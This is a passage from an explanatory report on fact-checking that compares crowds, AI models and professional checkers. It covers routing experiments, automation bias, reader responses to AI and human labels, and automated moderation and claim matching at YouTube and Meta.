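Only Meta Vote did better than the crowd alone, getting seven more statements right. With seven rules and only 120 statements, one rule could come out ahead by chance. The size of the gain is also surprising, because Meta Vote combines hard and soft voting, and both did worse than the crowd when applied to the whole group. On PolitiFact's full six-point scale, the best combination got 53 statements right and the crowd got 51. Under most rules, adding the weaker models to the stronger crowd reduced accuracy.

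Later studies of mixed groups are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Abels and Lenaerts (2025), who found that groups of 2 to 16 members performed better when they combined people and LLMs than when they contained only one or the other. The LLMs were individually more accurate, but the people's answers were more varied.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result from more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, and attributes it to people and AI making different errors. The people were medical professionals, so their judgements may have added more than those of untrained raters would.

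### Letting the software choose who decides

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the routing experiment closest to fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

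On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of online raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because these raters worked later and could include people who had already done the task. In an even later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference.

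Shi and colleagues (2026) and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains or none. The table compares the results, using people's majority or most common answers.

| Study | People alone | Software alone | Combined | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues (best voting rule) | 81.7% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 5.8 points |
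| Jain and colleagues (routing, no help) | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues (routing) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues (routing) | 62.5% | 65.3% | Varied | −0.3 points on average |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI, GPT-5-mini, was wrong on only 8.9% of items, which left little room to improve on the AI by adding human judgements. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which items people should decide.

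Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect router would have scored 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was slightly below the better of people or the model alone. The main difficulty was knowing which to trust on a given item.

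These results may understate what professionals could add, because the raters in all four studies were recruited online. A fact-checker with local knowledge or access to officials might correct more of the software's errors. But a newsroom would still need a way to find those errors without having the fact-checker review everything.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in many fields. They expressed effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative number means the human-AI combination did worse than the comparison.

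| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better one, deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better one, creating tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better one, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better one, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

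A deciding task means choosing from fixed options, and a creating task means producing something open-ended, such as text or an image. There were only 34 results for creating tasks, too few to rule out a gain of zero, but the difference between creating and deciding tasks was statistically significant.

One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

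A fact-check involves both kinds of task, because someone has to decide on a verdict and write an explanation. The meta-analysis therefore supports using AI to help draft explanations more strongly than showing people the AI's verdicts. But a well-written explanation can still be wrong, and the 34 results for creation tasks covered many kinds of work besides fact-checking.

Whether combining human and machine verdicts helps depends largely on which is more accurate alone. Online raters were less accurate than the AI in Jain and colleagues' study, so letting them make the final decision after seeing its verdict would probably give worse results than using the AI alone. Professional fact-checkers, however, agreed with one another on posts from X about as often as Grok-3 agreed with them, and on a new local claim they may find evidence that the software can't reach. The meta-analysis suggests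 that combining the two would help in such cases, although none of the experiments described here tested this directly.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about systems that average human and machine judgements or route each case to one or the other. The experiments also predate today's LLMs. As AI improves, it will probably outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks combinations have tended to be less accurate than AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including people may still be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

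### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is a likely reason why people advised by software so often do no better than the software alone. In one part of their study, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. When Sonnet's own answer was right, the accuracy of groups of three raters was 7.3 points higher with this help than without it. When Sonnet was wrong, the groups' accuracy was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without.

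Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 is about −0.8 points). Reporting only overall accuracy, which fell from 62.5% to 61.7%, would have hidden the loss of over two-fifths of the raters' useful corrections. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observed differences between conditions and do not prove that the help caused them.

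Offering alternatives was evidently not enough to make raters look for Sonnet's mistakes. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so raters didn't know which was Sonnet's top answer. Yet when that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's output mislead people. They gave ten separate groups of raters different amounts of information about the sentences on which the AI was least confident. Raters without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly.

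Showing raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than raters without help. A verdict with a confidence score also misled raters, even without the reasoning. Raters who saw only the evidence were more accurate than those without help when the AI was right (79.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0%). Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided the harm but did not improve accuracy.

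These results suggest that an explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. Jain and colleagues cite Schmitt and colleagues (2024), who similarly found that written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation but led to blind trust when the AI was wrong. In the meta-analysis, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, perhaps because the benefits and harms often balanced out.

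Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is more promising. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that this can reduce over-reliance on AI. In fact-checking, it saves little time because people must first reach their own verdict. But their judgement stays independent, so an editor can compare it with the software's and investigate further if they disagree. For routine claims, showing the evidence without the verdict may be a reasonable compromise, although its benefit disappeared as Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience.

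### Merging several draft notes

Supernotes use AI to create notes. Contributors to Community Notes often propose several notes for a post without any of them winning enough support. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that no note won enough support on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. For example, one post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One draft note said he lacked the authority, and another said his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the two points.

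To produce a Supernote, an LLM writes 100 candidates from different selections of the draft notes. The system rejects any that are too long, express opinions or contain links not in the drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random group of Community Notes raters would respond to each candidate. The system picks the one with the highest predicted score under the Community Notes formula, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

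De and colleagues showed 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, 12 posts from a pool of 100, each with a Supernote and the best existing note. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller follow-up, another group preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen LLM summaries 61.5% of the time, so the predicted ratings contributed something beyond the LLM's writing.

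The researchers included only posts where their own model predicted that the Supernote would outscore the existing notes and exceed 0.4, the threshold for display on X. Based on participants' actual ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, so many Supernotes might still not have been displayed. These scores are uncertain, however, because each Supernote had only about five ratings.

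The experiment also did not test whether the Supernotes were accurate. The system checks that links come from the drafts, but not that the linked pages support what the note says. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of health notes, found that raters often reward fluent writing even when its factual support is weak. An LLM that merges notes to please raters could make this problem worse unless someone checks the sources.

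## Experiments on how readers respond to machine and human verdicts

Experiments on fact-checks measure up to three outcomes: how much people say they trust the check, whether they believe the post, and whether they would share it. They measure more than one because these can differ. If a platform labels the flood photograph "false", a reader might say that she trusts the label but still believe that her city flooded. Or she might accept that the caption is false and share the photograph anyway because it is dramatic.

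Many of these experiments also measure discernment, the share of true posts that people believe minus the share of false posts they believe. A label that makes people doubt true and false posts equally does not raise discernment. Researchers calculate discernment in sharing the same way.

### The stated source of a check

Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, told 480 participants that a correction came from a human, an AI or the two working together. They also varied the topic (health or society) and whether the correction relied on facts or on logic. Crediting the AI alone lowered the perceived quality of the check and led to more negative attitudes, while crediting both raised perceived quality. If each participant saw only one source, there were about 160 people per source, and a simple comparison would need a difference of about 0.22 standard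 deviations to be statistically significant. The effects were therefore probably at least small.

In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults six headlines in simulated social media posts and attributed the checks to either an AI or human fact-checkers. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence. They saw AI as objective and precise but lacking human judgement, and these two views offset each other.

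With about 145 people per source, even a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations. The finding of equal trust is therefore compatible with a small penalty for AI, so the two studies may not conflict. The kind of correction also matters, since Chen, Dai and Mou (2026) found in *AI Claims Authority* that AI lost credibility when its corrections appealed to authority instead of evidence.

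People may rate an AI's fact-check lower than a human's and still change their minds because of it. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people and described the fact-checks as either human or AI-assisted. Reading them improved discernment even among people who had not viewed AI positively beforehand. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about messages on public policy.

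Some groups may respond better to fact-checking labels credited to AI. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement with political misinformation*, showed Republicans a simulated feed in which invented posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Labels credited to AI worked best, while those credited to independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference.

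This advantage may depend on AI seeming politically neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that portraying the chatbot as politically biased made it less persuasive. In the experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's checks when they knew Grok had made them. Knowing that Perplexity had made a check did not have this effect.

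Claims about a fact checker's accuracy can also change how people respond. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) studied corrections of misinformation about gun control. After a correction, people still believed the misinformation more if it fitted their existing views, but this tendency was weaker when the researchers described the checker as 97% accurate. A platform that advertised such a figure could mislead its users, because most of the posts it flagged could still be accurate if misleading posts were rare.

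### Correct, wrong and unsure verdicts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. They asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw the headlines in one of four ways: with no checks, with an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, with a button that revealed ChatGPT's answer, or with checks written by people.

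ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers than among those who saw no checks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who saw the human checks, discernment in belief was 18.1 points higher than with no checks. Discernment in sharing was 0.4 points lower with ChatGPT's answers and 9.0 points higher with the human checks.

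These results do not show that people prefer human checkers, because participants were not told that people had written the human checks. Those checks also gave clear verdicts and commented on the publisher's reliability. Most of the human checks' benefit came from increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. The human checks were added a year after the rest of the experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two kinds of check at the same time.

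He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a newer model, GPT 5.1 with live web search. In two studies with 705 Americans in total, participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline and then rated the headline again. The researchers gave each chatbot a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and matching news sources. The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot and study.

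The table separates the results by verdict. The ChatGPT column shows the change in the percentage of people who believed a headline, compared with people who saw no checks. For the first and second studies, the GPT 5.1 column shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Verdict | ChatGPT 3.5: belief | GPT 5.1: trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | No significant change | +0.93, +1.09 |
| True | False | −12.8 points | −0.96, −1.02 |
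| True | Unsure | No significant change | −0.63, +0.19 |
| False | False | No significant change | −0.78, −0.85 |
| False | True | Did not occur | +0.45, +0.27 |
| False | Unsure | +9.1 points | −0.49, −0.66 |

When GPT 5.1 wrongly rated a true headline as false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct rating. The chatbots' high accuracy therefore made them useful overall, but participants had little protection against their errors.

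Uncertain answers about false headlines had opposite effects in the two experiments. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often contained phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support. GPT 5.1 searched the web and began its uncertain answers with "Unverifiable", which sounds more like a warning. ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about only two false headlines, so its result may also reflect something particular to those headlines. Either way, a platform that labels a post "unverified" while it waits for human review should not assume that the label has no effect.

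Better accuracy cannot fully explain why GPT 5.1 had more effect, because ChatGPT's correct verdicts on false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in them. The way belief was measured may explain part of the difference, since a yes-or-no question does not detect when readers become more doubtful but still answer "yes". GPT 5.1 also cited sources and answered follow-up questions.

The study by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots would probably be less accurate on new claims.

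The experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* supports the more favourable result. Among 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

In the studies by He and colleagues, the chatbots' political leanings made little difference to their effect, with one exception. When a true headline conflicted with a participant's politics, a chatbot the participant saw as politically distant raised trust less. But when people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. On a real platform, many people may therefore never see a fact-check from a chatbot that leans the other way.

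### The implied truth effect

Labelling some false posts can make unlabelled posts seem more credible, because readers may assume that someone has checked them and found nothing wrong. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that this inference can be rational. Suppose a reader thinks that a share p of posts are false and that fact-checkers have checked a share c of all posts without mistakes. The probability that an unlabelled post is false is then p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

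Suppose half of posts are false. If fact-checkers label 75% of the false posts and none of the true ones, a missing label reduces the probability that a post is false from 50% to 20%. If they label 10% of the false posts, the probability falls only to 47%. A reader who knows that few posts get checked should therefore learn little from a missing label. But readers may overestimate how many posts get checked, and so trust unlabelled posts too much.

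Some people seem to assume that fact-checkers have verified any headline without a warning tag. In the first of two experiments, with 5,271 participants, Pennycook and colleagues put Facebook's "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on half of the false headlines. When they asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones, compared with 0.220 when no headline had a tag.

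The second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a much more obvious "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps in the feed | Stamped | Unstamped in a feed with "FALSE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| True | 40.9% | None stamped | 44.5% |

The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21%, because so many false headlines were stamped. If the two effects stayed the same size at lower coverage, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase how often they were shared overall. This threshold is rough, because readers who knew that coverage was low should draw weaker conclusions from a missing stamp.

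Coverage on real platforms can be low. The study of Supernotes found that most posts on X with proposed notes never get one with enough support to appear.

One remedy for the implied truth effect is to label true items as well. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps to three-quarters of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. But fact-checkers publish few verdicts on true claims, so labelling them would take a lot of extra work. Software could label many more true posts, but any false post it labelled "true" would probably gain credibility, as happened with GPT 5.1.

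### Bare labels and explanations

A label can give a verdict alone or also explain what is wrong with the post. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared the two approaches by showing 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no checks. In the others, every misleading post had a flag credited to experts, a flag credited to the community, or a real Community Note explaining the problem.

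The table gives average trust in the check on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns show, in percentage points, how much the checks changed ratings of how misleading the posts were, and the average improvement across both kinds of post.

| Check | Trust | Misleading posts | Accurate posts, unlabelled | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | +7.1 | −5.2 | 6.1 |
| Community flag | 0.57 | +6.0 | −5.1 | 5.5 |
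| Community Note | 0.63 | +9.6 | −3.2 | 6.4 |

People trusted the notes most, apparently because of the explanations, since they trusted unexplained flags from the community slightly less than unexplained flags from experts. However, the notes' overall advantage over expert flags was not statistically significant. The notes did more to help people recognise misleading posts, while the flags did more to make unlabelled posts seem credible.

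Trusting unlabelled posts helped people in this experiment because all of those posts were accurate. On a platform that labels only some misleading posts, the same inference would lead people to trust the misleading posts it missed. The experiment may therefore understate the advantage of notes over flags. On the other hand, Drolsbach and colleagues used only notes that X's raters had approved as helpful, and other notes may be less convincing.

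In a follow-up with 675 people, adding an explicit warning to the notes improved discernment by a further 1.7 points. The warning raised trust in the check by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and lowered it by 2.6 points among Biden supporters.

Adding an explanation to a warning does not always help. In *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), people rated false COVID-19 headlines as slightly more accurate when the warning included an explanation, although the difference was barely significant. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), people became better at detecting false news when researchers added invented details to a "machine learning" warning, but they said they trusted the system less. A platform that chose its labels by asking users which ones they trusted could therefore reject the more effective version.

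*More Than Just Warnings* (2025), an experiment with 537 people, found that more detailed credibility indicators led to more nuanced opinions and made people more willing to use a fact-checking system. The stated source made little difference to participants' opinions.

The wording of a short label can also mislead. In one experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated". An AI-generated picture can illustrate a true claim, so labeling how an image was made may reduce belief in some accurate posts.

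### From a survey to a real feed

Survey participants usually see a check at the same time as the post and have been paid to look at it. Even so, they forget some of what they see. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of the participants who saw warning labels said they had noticed them, but soon afterwards they correctly recalled an average of only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. People scrolling through a real feed may notice fewer labels, and many will have seen the post before anyone checks it.

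Readers may also ignore checks they have to open. When ChatGPT's answers were optional, about half the participants opened nearly all of them and the rest opened an average of 7.5 of 40. People who opened a correct "false" verdict were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not open it. The check probably did not cause this difference. People may have looked up headlines they already believed and then disregarded the answer.

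The effects may also be temporary. According to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, studies have often found that the effects of corrections fade within days or weeks. Most of the experiments described here measured responses immediately, so they may overstate the lasting change in belief.

Most surveys ask people about sharing only hypothetically. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that the headlines people say they would share also get shared most on Twitter. That supports using surveys to compare headlines, but it does not show that a label would reduce actual sharing by as much as it does in a survey. Hegemann used a simulated feed, which is closer to normal use because participants could react, comment and repost. But they engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and the analysis left out people who never engaged, so the results may not apply to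 users who mostly scroll without engaging.

The NewsGuard trial followed people as they browsed normally and found no average effect. Its labels rated whole sites, so the trial does not show how people would respond to verdicts on individual posts. Researchers can study those responses using Community Notes records, by comparing actual reposting before and after a note appears.

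## Platforms that automate decisions or send posts to professionals

Large platforms have used both automated checking and hybrid systems on millions of real posts. For several months in 2020, YouTube let software remove many videos without human review. Meta pays professional fact-checkers to judge posts on Facebook and Instagram, and uses software to apply their verdicts to copies. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies themselves, and their figures often combine misinformation with other rule-breaking.

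### YouTube's months with fewer reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos and people decide whether to remove them. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company let the software remove more videos on its own and warned that it would remove some acceptable ones. In August, YouTube said it had to choose between removing too much and too little. For violent extremism and child safety, it had accepted lower accuracy to catch more, and removals in those areas had more than tripled.

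The table uses YouTube's published figures for the quarters before and after the change.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The software clearly made more mistakes than the usual mix of software and people, but the figures don't show how many more. If every reinstated video had been removed by mistake, at least 1.4% of the removals in the second quarter were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because uploaders didn't appeal 97% of the removals. It was probably well below 50%, because people whose videos broke the rules had less reason to appeal.

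Automation made removal very fast. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* in September 2020 that more than half of the 11 million videos YouTube removed had come down before any user watched them. But he said that the software was less precise than people, and that YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter.

These figures are little help in judging how the software handled misinformation. YouTube's report had no separate category for it at the time, only a broad one for "spam, misleading and scams". In October 2020 the company said it had removed more than 200,000 videos with dangerous or misleading information about COVID-19 since February, compared with 11.4 million videos removed in a single quarter. The software could therefore have been wrong about most of the COVID-19 videos without changing the overall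 reinstatement rate much.

There is reason to expect software to do worse on misinformation than on nudity, which it can often recognise from the images alone. To recognise the flood photograph as misleading, software needs information about when and where it was taken. It also has to distinguish the post from a news report debunking it, which would contain the same picture.

Meta is now automating more of its moderation, this time by choice. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company said new LLMs had outperformed its existing software and human reviewers in a test on celebrity impersonation, a common scam tactic. It plans to move to such models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult cases. Impersonation is a favourable test because the software can compare a suspect account with the celebrity's real one, while a new factual claim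 often has no such reference.

### How a post travels through Meta's partnership

Meta's fact-checking partnership divides the work differently, because a professional decides every original verdict. These are the steps on Facebook, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the EU in the second half of 2025:

1. Software fills a queue with posts that are likely to be misinformation. Its signals include users' reports of "false information". During elections, disasters and conflicts, it also uses keywords to group related posts.
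2. Fact-checkers see the queue in a dashboard, with data to help them set priorities. They choose what to check, and can also rate posts they have found themselves.
3. A fact-checker investigates, which may include telephoning sources or authenticating a video, and then rates the post and writes an article.
4. Facebook adds a notice that leads to the article. It also warns people who try to share the post, notifies those who have already shared it, and may show it lower in the feed.
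5. Software looks for identical and nearly identical posts and treats them in the same way.

The flood photograph would probably get a "False" rating, because its caption states something untrue. The consequences depend on the rating.

| Rating | Notice on the post | Reach in the feed | Counts towards penalties for repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Greatly reduced | Yes |
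| Partly false | Yes | Reduced less | No |
| Missing context | Yes | No reduction listed | No |
| Satire or True | No, but Facebook attaches the article | No reduction listed | No |

Pages and accounts that repeatedly share posts rated "False" or "Altered" can temporarily lose reach, recommendations and the ability to advertise or earn money.

The fact-checker therefore decides the rating, and Meta decides the consequences for the person who posted. This matters most in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers agree least. A post could reach quite different audiences depending on whether a fact-checker rates it "Partly false" or "Missing context".

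### Claim matching and its errors

Fact-checkers cannot look at every copy of a popular post, so the partnership depends on claim matching. Exact copies of a file are the easiest to find. To find cropped or compressed copies of the flood photograph, software can reduce each image to a short numerical fingerprint and search for close matches. Finding the same claim in different words is harder because the software has to compare meanings, usually by converting each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring how close two lists are.

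Meta describes its matches as identical or nearly identical to a rated post. This cautious rule will miss some posts that repeat a false claim in new words. A looser rule would find more of them but would also catch acceptable posts, such as the museum's copy of the photograph with the correct date.

The base-rate effect is severe here because the software compares each rated post with an enormous number of others. Suppose a post has 140 copies among a billion posts, and the software finds all of them. If it also wrongly matches one in every ten million of the other posts, it will label about 100 posts that aren't copies, and its precision will be only 58%.

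Matching also multiplies the fact-checkers' own mistakes. Suppose they issue 1,000 verdicts, 5% of which are wrong, and software applies each verdict to 140 posts. The 50 wrong verdicts lead to 7,000 wrong labels. If 2% of the labels based on correct verdicts are false matches, that adds another 2,660 wrong labels.

The 7,000 labels outnumber the 2,660 false matches but are easier to correct. Reversing 50 verdicts removes all of the labels if the software also withdraws them from the copies. The false matches have no common cause that a fact-checker could fix, so the platform has to check a random sample of its labels to find them.

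In a case from Colombia, a Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of images that software removes automatically. In 2022 the company's Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, reported that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The rule concerned dangerous organisations, but software could apply a wrong fact-check to copies in the same way.

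### Volume and coverage

Between July and December 2025, Facebook put fact-checking labels on over 17 million items that people in the EU viewed. The labels drew on over 120,000 articles. That is about 140 items per article, but the ratio is rough because several articles can apply to the same item.

Many of the 120,000 articles must have been written before those six months, because Meta lists about 30 partner organisations in the EU, and each would otherwise have had to publish more than 20 articles a day. This suggests that claim matching keeps a verdict useful long after it is published.

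The report also has a column for the number of items that fact-checkers reviewed themselves, but the entry for every country is 0, so outsiders can't use it to work out how many of the 17 million labels came from matching. The report gives no error rate for the matches.

Matching allows Facebook to label posts in countries where the partnership has few fact-checkers. Eight EU countries have only one partner each, and in Cyprus, Finland and Hungary that partner is AFP. Malta has none, yet Facebook labelled over 68,000 items there. These were presumably posts that partners elsewhere had checked, or copies of them, so a false claim in Maltese about Maltese politics would be much less likely to get a label.

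In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) adds up Meta's reports for all of 2025 and gets 49.34 million labelled items in the EU. Mündges coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents many of Meta's partners. The total shows how widely software can apply fact-checkers' verdicts, but not what share of misleading posts were labelled.

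### Delay and effect

Software can label copies of a post as soon as they appear, but it can't label the original until a person has reviewed it. In a 2017 email published by BuzzFeed News, a Facebook manager told partners that a "false" rating reduced a story's future views by 80%, but that getting one typically took more than three days.

In one of the datasets described earlier, the median item had collected 95% of its views after about three days. Reducing the remaining views of such an item by 80% would prevent only about 4% of its total views. The partnership could prevent far more views on copies posted later and on posts still spreading after three days. The email is now nine years old, and Meta's EU report does not include delay among its measures of fact-checking.

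The report shows that people in most countries abandoned around half of their attempts to share labelled posts, with the share ranging from 28.7% in Romania to 62.4% in Portugal. People also abandon some attempts to share ordinary posts, but Meta gives no figure for those. If, for example, 50 of every 100 people stopped after seeing the warning but 10 would have stopped anyway, the warning deterred 40 of the other 90. The more people who would have stopped anyway, the smaller the warning's effect.

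The abandoned shares are consistent with the survey experiments described earlier, but they don't measure how much the labels reduce sharing on Facebook. Meta could measure this by withholding the warning from a small random group of users, but it hasn't published such a trial.

The penalties for repeat offenders seem to be only partly effective. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, estimates that 22% of eligible low-credibility accounts on Facebook were earning money from advertising, compared with 51% of high-credibility ones. On YouTube the figures were 81% and 90%. Science Feedback had to infer these figures from public signals. The wider gap on Facebook is consistent with Meta's penalties having some effect, but the two companies also differ in which accounts they allow to earn money.

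### The charge of over-enforcement

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the partnership in the United States. In the announcement, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, criticised both Meta's removals of content and its fact-checking programme. Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it thought one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. On fact-checking, Kaplan wrote that experts have their own biases, that they had checked too much legitimate political speech, and that labels and reduced reach had turned a programme meant to inform people into a tool of censorship.

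The figure of one or two in ten refers to mistaken removals by Meta's own software and reviewers under Meta's rules, not to errors by fact-checkers. Ending the partnership could not correct those mistakes, and Meta did not estimate in its announcement how often fact-checkers had been wrong.

Fact-checkers reply that they do not censor anyone. According to EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026), they consistently oppose removing content and prefer labels, warnings and expert context. This is a good answer to the claim that they took posts down, but a less convincing one to the claim that they limited posts' reach, because Meta's fact-checking partners knew that a "False" rating would sharply reduce a post's audience. Meta designed that penalty, though, and could have kept the labels without it.

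The charge of political bias is harder to settle. If the partners labelled more posts from one side, they might have been biased, or that side might have shared more false claims. A useful test would be to have people from across the political spectrum recheck a random sample of labelled posts without seeing the original verdicts. The existing evidence on agreement between fact-checkers is somewhat reassuring about clear falsehoods, but less so about which claims they choose to check, because two organisations can agree on every verdict and still overlook the same claims.

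The critics have a stronger case when a post is arguable and the penalty is heavy. A notice with a link harms an innocent user less than a large loss of reach does, so a platform could require less certainty to label a post than to reduce its reach. Meta already does this to some extent by treating posts rated "Missing context" more lightly than those rated "False".

### Where the partnership still runs

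The US partnership ended in April 2025, and Meta replaced it with notes written and rated by volunteers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by AFP's US bureau since then carry a note. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the partnership. Both claims could be true if the volunteers mostly write notes on posts that AFP did not check.

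Mündges points out that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country, so the end of the US partnership may also leave false posts from American publishers unchallenged around the world.

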